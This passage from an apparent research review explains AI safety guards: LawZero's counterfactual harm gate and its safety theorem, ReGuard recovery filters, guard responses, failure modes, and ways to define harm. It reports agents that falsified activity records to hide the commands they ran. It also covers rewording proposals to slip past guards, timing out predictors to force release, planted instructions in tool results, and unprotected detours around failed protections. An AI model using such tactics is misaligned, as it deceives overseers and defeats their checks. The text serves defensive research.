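LawZero's remedy is to ask counterfactual questions. Developers don't ask how likely the bank is to fail. They ask how likely it would be to fail if the predictor's answer were 2%, or 50%, or 90%. The question itself fixes the answer, so the predictor has nothing to choose and can only describe what would follow. An announced forecast q is consistent if the predictor would still give the same number after taking the announcement into account:

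q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

The term "do" means that something outside the predictor sets the answer. In the bank example, 2% and 90% both satisfy the equation. Ordinary program code around the predictor, called the scaffold, picks one by a written rule that people can inspect, such as taking the answer with the lowest predicted harm. Some forecasts have no consistent value because releasing them makes them false, as when a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers elsewhere. The scaffold can then release the value that comes closest to satisfying the equation.

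Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such counterfactual questions accurately is still an open problem. This is hardest when the question is about an answer the predictor would never normally give, because the data contain no record of what followed it.

### When the gate withholds an answer

The guardrail puts two counterfactual questions to the predictor: how likely the harm event H is if the system releases the answer q, and how likely it is if the system withholds it. The gate compares the two on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

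Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold))

The context, c, can include earlier questions and answers. The gate withholds the answer if Δ ≥ α and releases it otherwise. This α is a threshold for added risk and is unrelated to the α that set the shortlist of theories in the Bayesian bound. The "do" matters because a gate mostly releases safe answers, so a predictor that conditioned on the release as an ordinary observation would count it as evidence of safety.

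The same increase in probability can produce very different values of Δ:

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Added probability | Added log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 1.10 |
| 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

With α at 0.1, the gate withholds the first answer and releases the second, although each would cause two extra cases of harm per thousand. This is because the first answer triples a small risk, while the second hardly changes a large one.

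The scale therefore works well for detecting when a system makes a rare disaster much more likely. It works less well for an operator who cares about the number of people harmed, because the same α of 0.1 allows an answer to raise a 0.1% risk by at most about 0.01 percentage points but a 40% risk by up to about 2.4, some 230 times as much. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may not be true for the woman with a headache.

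Bengio and colleagues keep the log-odds finite by raising any probability below a small value ε to ε. This can hide large relative changes in the probability of very rare harms. If ε were 0.001, a rise from one in a million to nine in ten thousand would count as no change.

A second threshold, A_safe, covers the whole deployment. It limits the rise in log-odds that comes from using the guarded predictor throughout, compared with a system that withholds every answer:

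a(Q) = logit P(H | do(use the guarded predictor)) − logit P(H | do(always withhold))

A predictor is dangerous if a(Q) > A_safe. The formula uses the posterior P, so a predictor can't pass by underestimating its own risk. Nobody can calculate P exactly, so A_safe is a standard for judging predictors, not a second gate alongside the first.

A deployment's total risk can exceed A_safe even if the risk from each answer is below α. Suppose a hundred released answers each add 0.05 to the log-odds of the same harm, and these additions accumulate. Together they add 5, which raises a risk of 0.1% to about 13%, even though the risk from each answer was far below an α of 0.1. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing A_safe among the expected releases or keeping a running budget. Either way, someone would first have to show how the risks of separate answers combine in that deployment.

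### The safety theorem

Training involves chance, so repeating a run produces a slightly different predictor each time. The paper's main theorem limits the probability that a run produces a dangerous one:

ν(Q is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Here ν is the probability over training runs, and the bound holds at every step of training. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Before training, when a network's settings are random, some share of the predictors in each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these shares, and C_bad limits how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

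The proof is short because if the dangerous share is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, it is at most that overall. The strength of this bound depends on how small the two numbers are, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental health chatbot whose guard would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users for all the users to come to severe harm. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

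Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. That caution is needed because errors in neural networks often have a common cause. A predictor that treats any reply with a warm tone as safe might misjudge all 10,000 in the same way. If 1% of predictors had that fault, about 1% would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors line up with changes that barely affect the training loss.

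The argument for a modest C_bad depends on consequence invariance. Training rewards predictors for accuracy and consistency, not for causing harm, so it could favour harmful predictors only by accident. This argument is plausible for deliberate scheming but weaker for a shared blind spot, which training for accuracy might preserve because the data contain few examples that would expose it.

A simpler result holds even if both arguments fail. With unlimited computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it is safe if the posterior meets the A_safe limit. This result does not show that the unfinished predictor a company would actually use is safe.

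### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only the danger that the predictor itself ends up working towards harm. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and the use of an honest predictor by people for harmful ends. They also exclude deployments in which several predictors interact, and agents built on top of a predictor.

These exclusions matter a great deal for action blocking. A single wrong estimate is enough to lose the backup folder, so that harm does not require coordination. An actor that searches for such errors makes the loss more likely.

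The theorem is far from covering this case, and is better evidence that the predictor won't become a threat than that it will block an agent's harmful actions. For example, a predictor that has learned nothing gives harm the same probability whether or not an action goes ahead, so Δ is always 0 and the gate releases everything. That is mostly harmless if the system releases only the predictor's own answers, which would be useless, but it leaves a capable agent behind the gate unchecked.

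### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that the safety case rests on unproven assumptions. Bengio and colleagues accept this and propose a way to test the assumptions. Researchers would train many predictors, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but a search that found none would not confirm it, since it might have missed some.

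A related worry is that a predictor's internal calculations may contain information that its answers don't reflect. If those calculations register that the folder matters but the answer is still 0.5%, honest training has failed in a way that outsiders can't see. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor's estimates depend directly on its explanations, so a false explanation should usually make the estimates less accurate, and training would correct it. They concede that this only partly solves the problem, because some of the internal information may never be put into words.

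The design could also be expensive. LawZero would eventually train the predictor from scratch, on data converted into attributed records. A guard as large as its actor might roughly double the computing needed for every action it checks. Bengio and colleagues claim that the predictor should retain an ordinary language model's knowledge if it uses the same kind of network, data and computing power, but they have not tested this. Operators could cut running costs by checking only the riskier actions, as OpenAI does in Codex.

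The full design may arrive too late. To address this, the 2025 proposal includes a short-term guardrail, which LawZero would make by fine-tuning an existing frontier model to generate explanations of what could go wrong. That could be ready much sooner. However, the existing model would already have learned from human writing and human approval, so the guardrail might inherit the drives that the full design is supposed to avoid. Bengio and colleagues promise only weaker assurances from it.

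Finally, people can build an agent around a predictor that has no goals. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent with a certain aim would do next and carry out each answer. In the 2025 proposal, a second copy of the predictor screens questions and answers for harm. Fornasiere and colleagues would also stop members of the public from asking how agents would behave. That rule could only apply to outside users, because a guard needs to forecast what the actor will do. Bengio and colleagues add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international treaties.

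Lu and Bengio would build such an agent on purpose. In their architecture, a scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, and the predictor estimates the consequences. If the scaffold proposes installing a software patch, the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. The system can then allow the patch, ask for further checks, refer it to a person or withhold it. The goals are supposed to be visible in the scaffold's code, but a scaffold that plans well will probably rely on a language model. The predictor would then again be checking an actor that may have aims of its own.

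Lu and Bengio treat the predictor as one control among several, and the Hugging Face case shows why it needs the others. Agents there found a way to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale. An honest predictor that received the false record would forecast the effects of the wrong command. The architecture therefore includes independent checks and a separate monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel, so the agent can't alter the monitor's records.

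### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero has published a design, a mathematical framework and requirements for training. The 2026 paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it and reports no experiments on a working predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues write that development is under way and that they are testing each component at increasing scale, but they give no results. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on attributed records with the new training objective to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately, which would take fairly few resources.

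LawZero now has much more money for such work. It secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments in 2026, according to the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. It plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

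## The case for correcting a risky action instead of refusing it

Most guards respond to danger by stopping something. LawZero's gate withholds an answer, and SeerGuard ends the task. Stopping works well when doing nothing leaves everything as it was, as in the example of the folder "backup_old".

Stopping is riskier when a system is in the middle of a task. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that steers a car. Refusing to give a steering command while the car speeds towards an obstacle can cause a crash.

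Stopping a half-finished transaction can cause the same problem. Suppose an agent changing a traveller's flight has cancelled the old ticket and is about to buy a new one when a guard flags the price. If the guard ends the task there, the traveller has no flight. A cheaper ticket would be the best correction, but even the expensive one might be better than none.

To correct a dangerous action, a guard needs a safe one to replace it with, and it has to step in while the replacement can still work. Control engineers have long used safety filters for this.

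### How a safety filter works

According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a safety filter has three parts. A monitor checks whether a proposed action keeps the system safe, a fallback policy can keep it safe, and an intervention rule replaces the proposed action when the monitor rejects it. Pandya and colleagues also call the fallback a recovery policy.

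The engineer first defines a failure margin ℓ(s), which measures how far the state s is from failure and is negative once failure has happened. For a car, it could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The present margin is not enough to judge safety, because a fast car can be several metres from a wall and already unable to avoid it. The filter therefore uses a value function, the worst future margin under the best possible driving:

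V(s) = max over policies π of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) ]

The minimum is the closest the car ever comes to failure, and the maximum picks the policy that keeps this distance as large as possible. If V(s) is negative, no driver could prevent the crash. For a proposed action a that leads to the state s′, the filter calculates:

Q(s, a) = min{ℓ(s′), V(s′)}

It releases the action if Q(s, a) > 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q.

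This example uses numbers from the driving test in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), an earlier version of the paper. A car moves at a constant 10 metres per second, can't brake, and has a turning radius of 12 metres. The agent chooses a direction every half-second, so the car covers 5 metres per step. Suppose the car is heading straight for a long wall, with open space to one side. Even if it turns as sharply as it can, it travels another 12 metres towards the wall before it runs parallel to it, so V is the distance to the wall minus 12 metres.

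| Distance to wall | V now | Q of driving straight on | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 m | 14 m | 9 m | Release |
| 21 m | 9 m | 4 m | Release |
| 16 m | 4 m | −1 m | Turn instead |

The filter takes over at 16 metres, and the car passes 4 metres from the wall. A guard that checks only whether the next step ends in a crash would let the car drive straight on at 16, 11 and 6 metres. It would detect the crash at 1 metre, when it had long been too late to turn away.

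The agent keeps more freedom when the recovery policy is more capable. If the policy could only manage a turn with a radius of 24 metres, the filter would have to take over at 26 metres. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), an earlier proposal to use safety filters on AI systems, also argues that a weak recovery policy forces the filter to intervene often.

A filter that takes over only at the last moment restricts the agent least, but it can make a car swerve back and forth if the agent keeps steering toward a wall. Some filters instead calculate the safe action closest to the proposed one at every step, which gives smoother corrections.

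Researchers who train agents by trial and error call a similar method shielding, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to Alshiekh and colleagues (2018). A shield changes or rejects unsafe actions before they take effect. When the agent chooses from a fixed list, the shield can remove the unsafe choices beforehand, much as SafeMCP removes dangerous tools.

### Adapting the filter to language models

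Engineers have equations for how a car turns, but nobody has them for how a website or an office behaves, so Pandya and colleagues train a language model to estimate Q from a text description of the situation. Their model, ReGuard, is a fine-tuned version of a small Llama model with one billion parameters.

The model practises in a simulator that reports the failure margin after each step. Training pushes its estimates towards this target:

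Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(s′) + γ × min{ℓ(s′), max Q(z′, a′)}

Here z is the model's internal representation of what it has read, z′ is the representation after the action, and the maximum is taken over the possible next actions a′. When γ is 0.99, the target is almost the same as the filter's formula. The small extra weight on the immediate margin makes repeated updates converge to one answer.

A language model already calculates a score for every possible next token. Pandya and colleagues train these scores to serve as Q-values. In the driving test, the model chooses between steering left, steering right and going straight, and each choice's score estimates the worst margin that would follow. The monitor checks whether the score of the agent's proposed action is positive, and the recovery policy picks the choice with the highest score. Because the same model serves as both monitor and recovery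 policy, it learns to step in while its own recovery can still succeed.

Writing whole sentences is harder, because a model that only maximises safety scores soon produces gibberish. For that task, the method combines the safety scores with the original model's scores. Training took between 66 and 150 hours on a single graphics card, depending on the task.

### Results in driving, shopping and giving advice

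Pandya and colleagues first let each model steer the car the whole way to a goal, past two obstacles. The remaining runs in each row mostly ended with the car crashing or leaving the road.

| Model in control | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|
| Same training method, but with exact positions instead of text | 85.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% |
| Recovery model trained on another LLM's safety verdicts | 44.4% |
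| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% |

ReGuard had practised on this task and the general models had not. Newer models with more time to reason might do much better.

The researchers then used ReGuard as a filter around three other Llama models. For comparison, they built a flag-and-block guard in the style of Llama Guard, which was trained to recognise actions that would cause a crash at the next step and could respond only by ending the run. ReGuard produced the highest share of safe arrivals with every agent. The flag-and-block guard had the fewest failures, but only because ending a run before impact did not count as a failure, whereas a real car that couldn't brake would still crash. The guard's share of safe arrivals was no higher than that of the unguarded agents.

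Giving the flag-and-block guard a recovery policy hardly helped. One of the policies reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered throughout, but it helped little as a backup because the alarms came too late, like the alarm 1 metre from the wall. This is good evidence that recovery depends on looking ahead. It is weaker evidence about classifiers in general, because developers could train one to recognise positions from which a crash is unavoidable.

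ReGuard was also overconfident. Among the actions from which its own recovery went on to fail, its monitor flagged only 56%.

In the shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before an automatic checkout and could remove at most five items. One cart held seven items worth $469.89. An unguarded Llama model removed five but left one that cost $101.99, for a total of $118.98. ReGuard got the total down to $40.94. Across eight starting carts, ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded in seven, and the untrained Llama models in four or five. Pandya and colleagues did not test a flag-and-block guard here. A guard that cancelled the checkout would also have prevented overspending, but the user would have received nothing.

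In the third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a driver played by another language model. The driver reached the goal safely in 64.2% of runs with the advice, compared with 44.9% without it. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, the figures were 41.6% and 26.4%. For this driver, ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put the direction in capitals. It intervened at more than 60% of steps with either driver. ReGuard was given the correct direction, so the test mostly measured how well it could persuade the driver.

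That kind of training conflicts with LawZero's approach, which would never reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. ReGuard learns to use whatever words make the driver turn. A recovery policy needs a goal, even if only to avoid failure, so developers who want a disinterested predictor would have to keep it separate from the system that makes corrections.

Pandya and colleagues give no formal guarantee of safety. Their method also needs a simulator that reports failures reliably and a failure margin fixed in advance. Such a margin is easy to measure when it is the distance to a wall or the money left in a budget, but it is much less clear how to measure how close an office is to losing a file that someone will need next year.

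### Choosing a response to a flag

Most agents that work with files and forms have no trained recovery policy, so their guards have to choose from simpler responses.

| Response | Most suitable when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block without a reason | Doing nothing is safe and the agent may be hostile | The agent may repeat the same action |
| Block with a reason | The agent is competent but lacks information | A hostile agent learns what to disguise |
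| Substitute another action | There is no time to ask, or a small change is enough | The user may not want the substitute |
| Ask a person | Permission is unclear and the task can wait | Slow, and people who get many requests approve them carelessly |
| Stop the task | The agent seems to be compromised | Work may be left half finished |

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) compared several of these responses in *LEANGUARD*. They wrote rules for customer service agents in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, and tested five Qwen models. When the guard refused a call without giving a reason, the agents often tried the same call again. When it added the broken rule and a hint, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The number of refused actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 34 to 48, still only 9.1% of refused actions. The share of tasks completed rose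 from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sankar and colleagues also wrote a program that looks for a small change that would make a refused call acceptable. If an agent tries to send a refund to the wrong card, for example, the program can substitute the original payment method and prove that the rules allow it. Of 1,613 refusals, 252 were due to wrong details in the call, and the program found a substitute for 88 of these, typically within two milliseconds. Changing the details would not have fixed the other 1,361. Some needed an earlier step or the customer's approval, and in some cases the agent should not have made a call at all. The researchers ran the program on recordings, so no agent has yet used its substitutes. The proof covers only the written rules, and someone still has to specify which changes respect the customer's wishes.

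Giving the agent a reason or a substitute action is most useful when only part of a task is dangerous. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIAD, whose guard returns "proceed", "update" or "refuse". It returns "update" to have the agent drop the harmful part, such as an instruction planted in a search result, and carry on with the user's request. In TRIAD the agent revises only its next action, while in SafePred it also rewrites the plan for the whole task.

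Sun and colleagues compared their guard with the same model before training, which refused much more often. The figures are averages over four agents.

| | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in tool results, untrained guard | 5.4% | 26.5% |
| Instructions planted in tool results, trained guard | 7.8% | 72.7% |
| Instructions planted in the user's request, untrained guard | 5.6% | 26.3% |
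| Instructions planted in the user's request, trained guard | 13.0% | 64.5% |

Correcting the agent preserved far more of the user's work but let more attacks through. This may be a good trade-off for a shopping assistant, but probably not for an agent with access to a company's bank account. Correction also doesn't always make agents measurably safer. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), adding plan revision to a check that already blocked unsafe actions made no significant difference to how many unsafe actions agents took.

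When the guard asks a person for approval, the approval should cover only the action the person saw. Otherwise an agent could get permission for a $20 refund and then issue one for $200. LeanGuard ties each approval to the exact call and the current state of the records, and lets the agent use the approval only once. In the tests, however, another language model played the customer who gave the approval. Asking also takes time, and no one could answer a permission request in the half-second between two steering commands.

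Stopping a task safely can take several more actions. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews supervisors that bring a faulty car to a "minimal-risk condition", such as being stopped at the roadside, and keep it safe on the way there. Engineers can also plan normal operation so that there is always a safe way to stop, as *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) proposes for robots. The flight agent could do this by buying the new ticket before it cancels the old one. If a guard then stopped the agent between the two steps, the traveller would still have a flight.

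### How many attempts an agent should get

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested a guard on ordinary computer tasks. The guard receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action. It labels the action "allowed" if it is a suitable next step, "unrelated" if it is harmless but doesn't serve the task, and "unsafe" if it could do damage the task doesn't require. If the action is unrelated or unsafe, the guard blocks it and returns a short explanation. The agent may then revise its proposal twice before the run ends.

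Each of the 45 tasks has a harmless instruction and a tempting shortcut. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds other history. Deleting all the history would complete the task but destroy records the user wanted to keep. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the guard was Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
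| Completed with damage | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Ended after three rejected proposals | – | 4.4% |

These percentages correspond to very few runs. The guard turned one damaging run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted one run that would have gone well. The other 15 damaging runs went ahead. In a separate test, the guard labelled 79.9% of 324 actions correctly, but only about half of the 58 from tasks with such shortcuts. A guard can't correct an action it hasn't recognised as dangerous, so a better explanation or more chances to revise would have done little for most of the damaging runs. The guard was also reactive, so the test doesn't show whether a forecast would have caught more of the shortcuts.

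A larger budget gives an honest agent more chances to find a safe alternative, but it also gives a harmful proposal more chances to get through. Suppose the guard misses 5% of unsafe proposals, the agent submits nothing but unsafe ones, and the guard's errors are independent. The chance that at least one of n proposals gets through is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each unsafe proposal independently has a 5% chance of getting past the guard, the chance that at least one gets through is 5% for one attempt, 14% for three and 23% for five. To keep that risk at 5% over five attempts, the guard could miss only about 1% of unsafe proposals.

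Real errors are rarely independent. If the agent resubmits the same action in the same words, the guard will probably reject it again, so the extra attempts add little risk. But if the explanations help the agent find wording that the guard accepts, the risk grows with each attempt and the total could be well above 23%. In *RAIL Guard*, no agent switched to a different unsafe action in 31 revision attempts. This is reassuring about ordinary agents, although a true rate as high as 9% could still produce that result.

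Most of the benefit seems to come from the first revision. TRIAD allows three attempts, and in 93.4% of the 1,885 cases where the guard requested an update, it reached a final verdict after one more revision. Only 2.5% used up all three attempts. A limit of two or three attempts therefore hinders honest agents very little.

The limit on attempts should also cover the whole task. OSGuard counts attempts separately for each state of the computer, so a hostile agent could take one harmless step and then get three new attempts. Claude Code's limit of twenty refusals per session prevents an agent from doing this indefinitely.

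### When the guard itself fails

A predictor can crash, lose its connection or take too long to respond. The gate then has no estimate to compare with the threshold, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it should do. Zhao and colleagues treat this failure separately from an exhausted revision budget and give it its own setting in their test system. An operator might reasonably end the task after three rejected proposals but try again after a lost connection.

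A guard "fails open" if it releases the action when the predictor returns no forecast, and "fails closed" if it blocks the action. Failing open lets the agent keep working, but an attacker who can make the predictor time out, perhaps with an extremely long file, can get any action released. For payments, deletions and messages, failing closed is usually better because the agent can try again later.

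LeanGuard blocks a call if even one piece of information it needs is missing. Suppose a rule forbids refunds on orders that a customer has already returned, and the order's status fails to load. A carelessly written program might find no sign of a return and approve the refund, but LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and blocks the call. The drawback is that faults in the software connecting LeanGuard to the records can also block calls. Such faults accounted for 72 of the 1,702 calls it stopped in the customer service tests.

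Releasing the agent's command to the car could lead to a crash, and so could blocking it. Waiting is no better, because the car would travel 70 metres during a seven-second check, which is about how long SafePred's takes. The car needs a fallback that still works without the predictor, such as a simple program that steers towards open space. Switching to the fallback can also go wrong, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* notes that researchers working on safety algorithms tend to neglect this.

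Blocking one action may also not stop an agent that is good at working around obstacles. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) examines cases in which a protective service fails and the agent, with no attacker involved, finishes the task another way, without the same protection. For instance, if an encrypted file transfer stopped working, an agent might send the file as an ordinary email attachment. The paper proposes recording which protections the task requires, checking every alternative plan against that list, and checking the conditions again when the action takes effect.

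## What should count as harm, and compared with what

Three predictors could forecast the same consequences of deleting "backup_old" and still give the gate different risk estimates if they used different definitions of harm. If harm means a file is gone for good, the risk is close to 100%. If it means someone in the office needs a lost file within a year, the risk is 30%, as before. If it means the company fails its audit, the risk might be 5%, because the accountants could probably rebuild the records from bank statements. With a threshold of 10%, the gate would allow the deletion only under the audit definition.

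Guards that output labels have the same problem, because someone has to decide what "unsafe" means before labelling the training examples. Bengio and colleagues treat the choice of harm event as a value judgement that people should make, and leave it to whoever designs the system. They add that a definition that held up against a capable system trying to get around it would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human aims.

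### Rules, bad states and caused harm

The guards described so far define the harm event in three different ways.

| Definition | Example for the backup folder | What the guard has to work out | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a written rule | The agent deletes a file the user did not name | Whether the action fits the rule | Stops harmless breaches and misses harm that no rule covers |
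| Arrival in a bad state | The only copy of a needed file is gone | What the drive will contain afterwards | Blames the action for damage that would have happened anyway |
| Harm caused by this action | Someone loses a needed file that they would otherwise have kept | What will happen, and what would have happened otherwise | Depends heavily on what "otherwise" means |

SafePred and LeanGuard use written rules. A breach is easy to check, but it doesn't show that anyone is worse off.

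SafeMCP, ProbGuard and ReGuard (through its failure margin) check for bad states. This works well for a car, since hitting a wall is bad whatever led to it. It works less well when people can be harmed without ending up badly off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give the example of a thief who steals half of someone's lottery winnings. The victim is still rich, so there is no bad state to detect.

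The opposite mistake is to count bad outcomes that the system did not cause. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment that rises and falls with the market. If it is risk-averse enough, it will cut or cancel the investment rather than make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, because the trade leaves the market's swings in place. It treats market losses as if it had caused them.

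### Choosing the baseline

To determine whether an action caused harm, a guard needs a baseline to compare the result with. The three obvious candidates are doing nothing, where the guard holds the action and everything else carries on; the ordinary course of events, meaning what people in that position usually do; and the situation just before the action.

Suppose the woman with the headache has a 4% risk of an overdose after reading the chatbot's first draft. If she gets no reply, she guesses the dose, and the risk is 6%. A pharmacist would normally ask about the cold remedy, and asking would lower the risk to 0.3%. In the office, people routinely delete folders that nobody has opened for a year. The gate stops any action that adds more than one percentage point of risk to the baseline.

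| Baseline | Draft reply, 4% risk | Deletion, 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Baseline risk 6%, so release | Baseline risk 0%, so stop |
| Ordinary course of events | Baseline risk 0.3%, so stop | Baseline risk 30%, so release |
| Situation before the action | No overdose yet, so stop | Accounts still there, so stop |

Each baseline has a weakness. Comparing with the office's usual practice makes the deletion look acceptable, because that practice is careless. Comparing with the situation beforehand counts every later misfortune against the action, even those that would have happened anyway, so it would discourage a doctor from treating anyone who is already very ill. Comparing with silence lets the draft reply through, even though one revision would make it much safer.

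The log-odds rule of Bengio and colleagues also uses silence as the baseline, but its assumption that withholding is the cautious choice is wrong here. A guard with a fixed 1% limit on total risk would block the draft, and if no revision followed, the woman would get no reply, which is the most dangerous of the three outcomes. It would be better to rank the available responses, including silence. The gate would then send the draft back to be revised into the 0.3% reply, and release the original draft only if the revision failed.

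For advice, the most natural baseline may be what the person would have done without it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies this baseline to software that shortens the list of answers an expert chooses from. The software causes harm when the expert would have been right alone but gets it wrong with the shorter list. The user sets a limit on the average harm.

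### Counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a formula. They describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. A drastic treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With both treatments 80% of patients survive, but only the drastic one kills people who would have recovered without it.

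The expected harm of an action a, compared with a default action d, is:

h(a) = E[ max{0, U(Y_d) − U(Y_a)} ]

Y_a is what happens to a person after the action, Y_d is what would have happened to the same person after the default, and U measures how good each outcome is for that person. If survival counts as 1, death as 0, and the default is no treatment, h is the chance that a patient dies who would have lived without treatment. For the mild treatment h is 0, and for the drastic one it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The expected benefit, calculated the same way with the two outcomes swapped, is 0.3 for the mild treatment and 0.4 for the drastic one, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both.

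A decision-maker who wants to avoid causing harm can subtract an extra penalty, λ × h, from the expected value. With any λ above zero, they would choose the mild treatment. Richens and colleagues tried this on a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, fitted to trial data. Compared with the most effective dose, a slightly lower one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. They defined harm as worse symptoms than with no drug, so the calculation left out side effects.

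A guard has trouble telling whether an action harms someone because nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without it. If half of untreated patients die and a fifth of treated ones do, then between 0% and 20% of all patients could be people who would live without the treatment but die because of it. Narrowing that range takes a causal model of how the treatment works. LawZero's rule compares only the two overall risks, so it would give the same score to a treatment at either end of the range. It could distinguish them if the designers defined the harm event more narrowly, as death from the treatment itself.

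Richens and colleagues also prove that a system pursuing any objective based only on actual outcomes will choose needlessly harmful actions after certain changes in its environment, even if developers retrain it in the changed environment. They don't show how common such changes are.

Richens and colleagues' definition has trouble with the case of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that sets off a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero harm because the doctor took the default action. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, consider this a serious flaw. Richens and colleagues reply that anyone asking whether the drug hurt the patient is implicitly comparing it with no drug, so giving no drug should be the default. This is a reasonable answer after the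 event, but a guard's designers have to choose the default before they know what will go wrong.

### Harm measured against a default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default level of well-being. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions, and harms them strictly if it also meets the last one:

- The person ends up below the default level.
- The action, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.
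- The alternative would have left the person at least as well off as they are now.

The default level separates harm from a failure to help. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

The condition about causes covers cases in which the damage would have happened anyway. Suppose the office agent deletes the accounts on Thursday, and an automatic clean-up would have erased them on Friday. Compared with doing nothing, the deletion caused no lasting loss. But Beckers and colleagues allow some actual facts to be held fixed when asking what would have happened otherwise. One such fact is that the clean-up did not erase the accounts, because they were already gone. If that fact is held fixed and the agent does not delete the accounts, they survive, so the agent caused the loss.

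The same flexibility can lead to blaming people who could not have helped. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer stays on the bank. The officer stays, and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way. The condition for strict harm doesn't rule out this verdict, because a rescue would have left the soldier no worse off.

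Richens and colleagues avoid this verdict by letting the analyst choose which chains of cause and effect to count. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst too much freedom to get the desired answer.

The formula from Richens and colleagues is more practical for a gate because it gives the expected amount of harm before anyone acts. The definition from Beckers and colleagues gives a yes-or-no answer about a fully described situation, which suits an investigation after an accident. In the clean-up example, an investigator might rightly blame the agent, but a gate that blocked the agent would preserve the files only until Friday.

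### Safety specifications

A general account of harm still has to be turned into something software can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) calls this a safety specification, a statement of which results are acceptable. A verifier uses a world model to prove or calculate how likely an AI system's output is to meet the specification. The proof covers only what the specification includes, so an agent proven never to delete a file without permission could still overwrite the file with a blank one.

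Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would capture everything people might want in every situation. SafePred's plain-language rules, which an LLM interprets, would be at level 2. LeanGuard's hand-written formal rules fit level 3. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks determine what some of its terms refer to in the real world.

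Harm is a vague concept with disputed edge cases, so designers often use a measurable proxy instead. Such proxies can fail once a system starts optimising for them. For example, if an office measures harm by counting complaints, an agent that tries to keep complaints down may learn to delete files that nobody will miss for months.

One remedy is a rule stricter than necessary, such as never deleting the last copy of anything. Another is to use several specifications at once. Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that the system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep doing more. "Keep the risk of data loss below 1%" meets this requirement, but "make the office as safe as possible" may not. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this kind of guaranteed safety as a research area, but notes that suitable world models are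 still hard to build.

### Severity and reversibility

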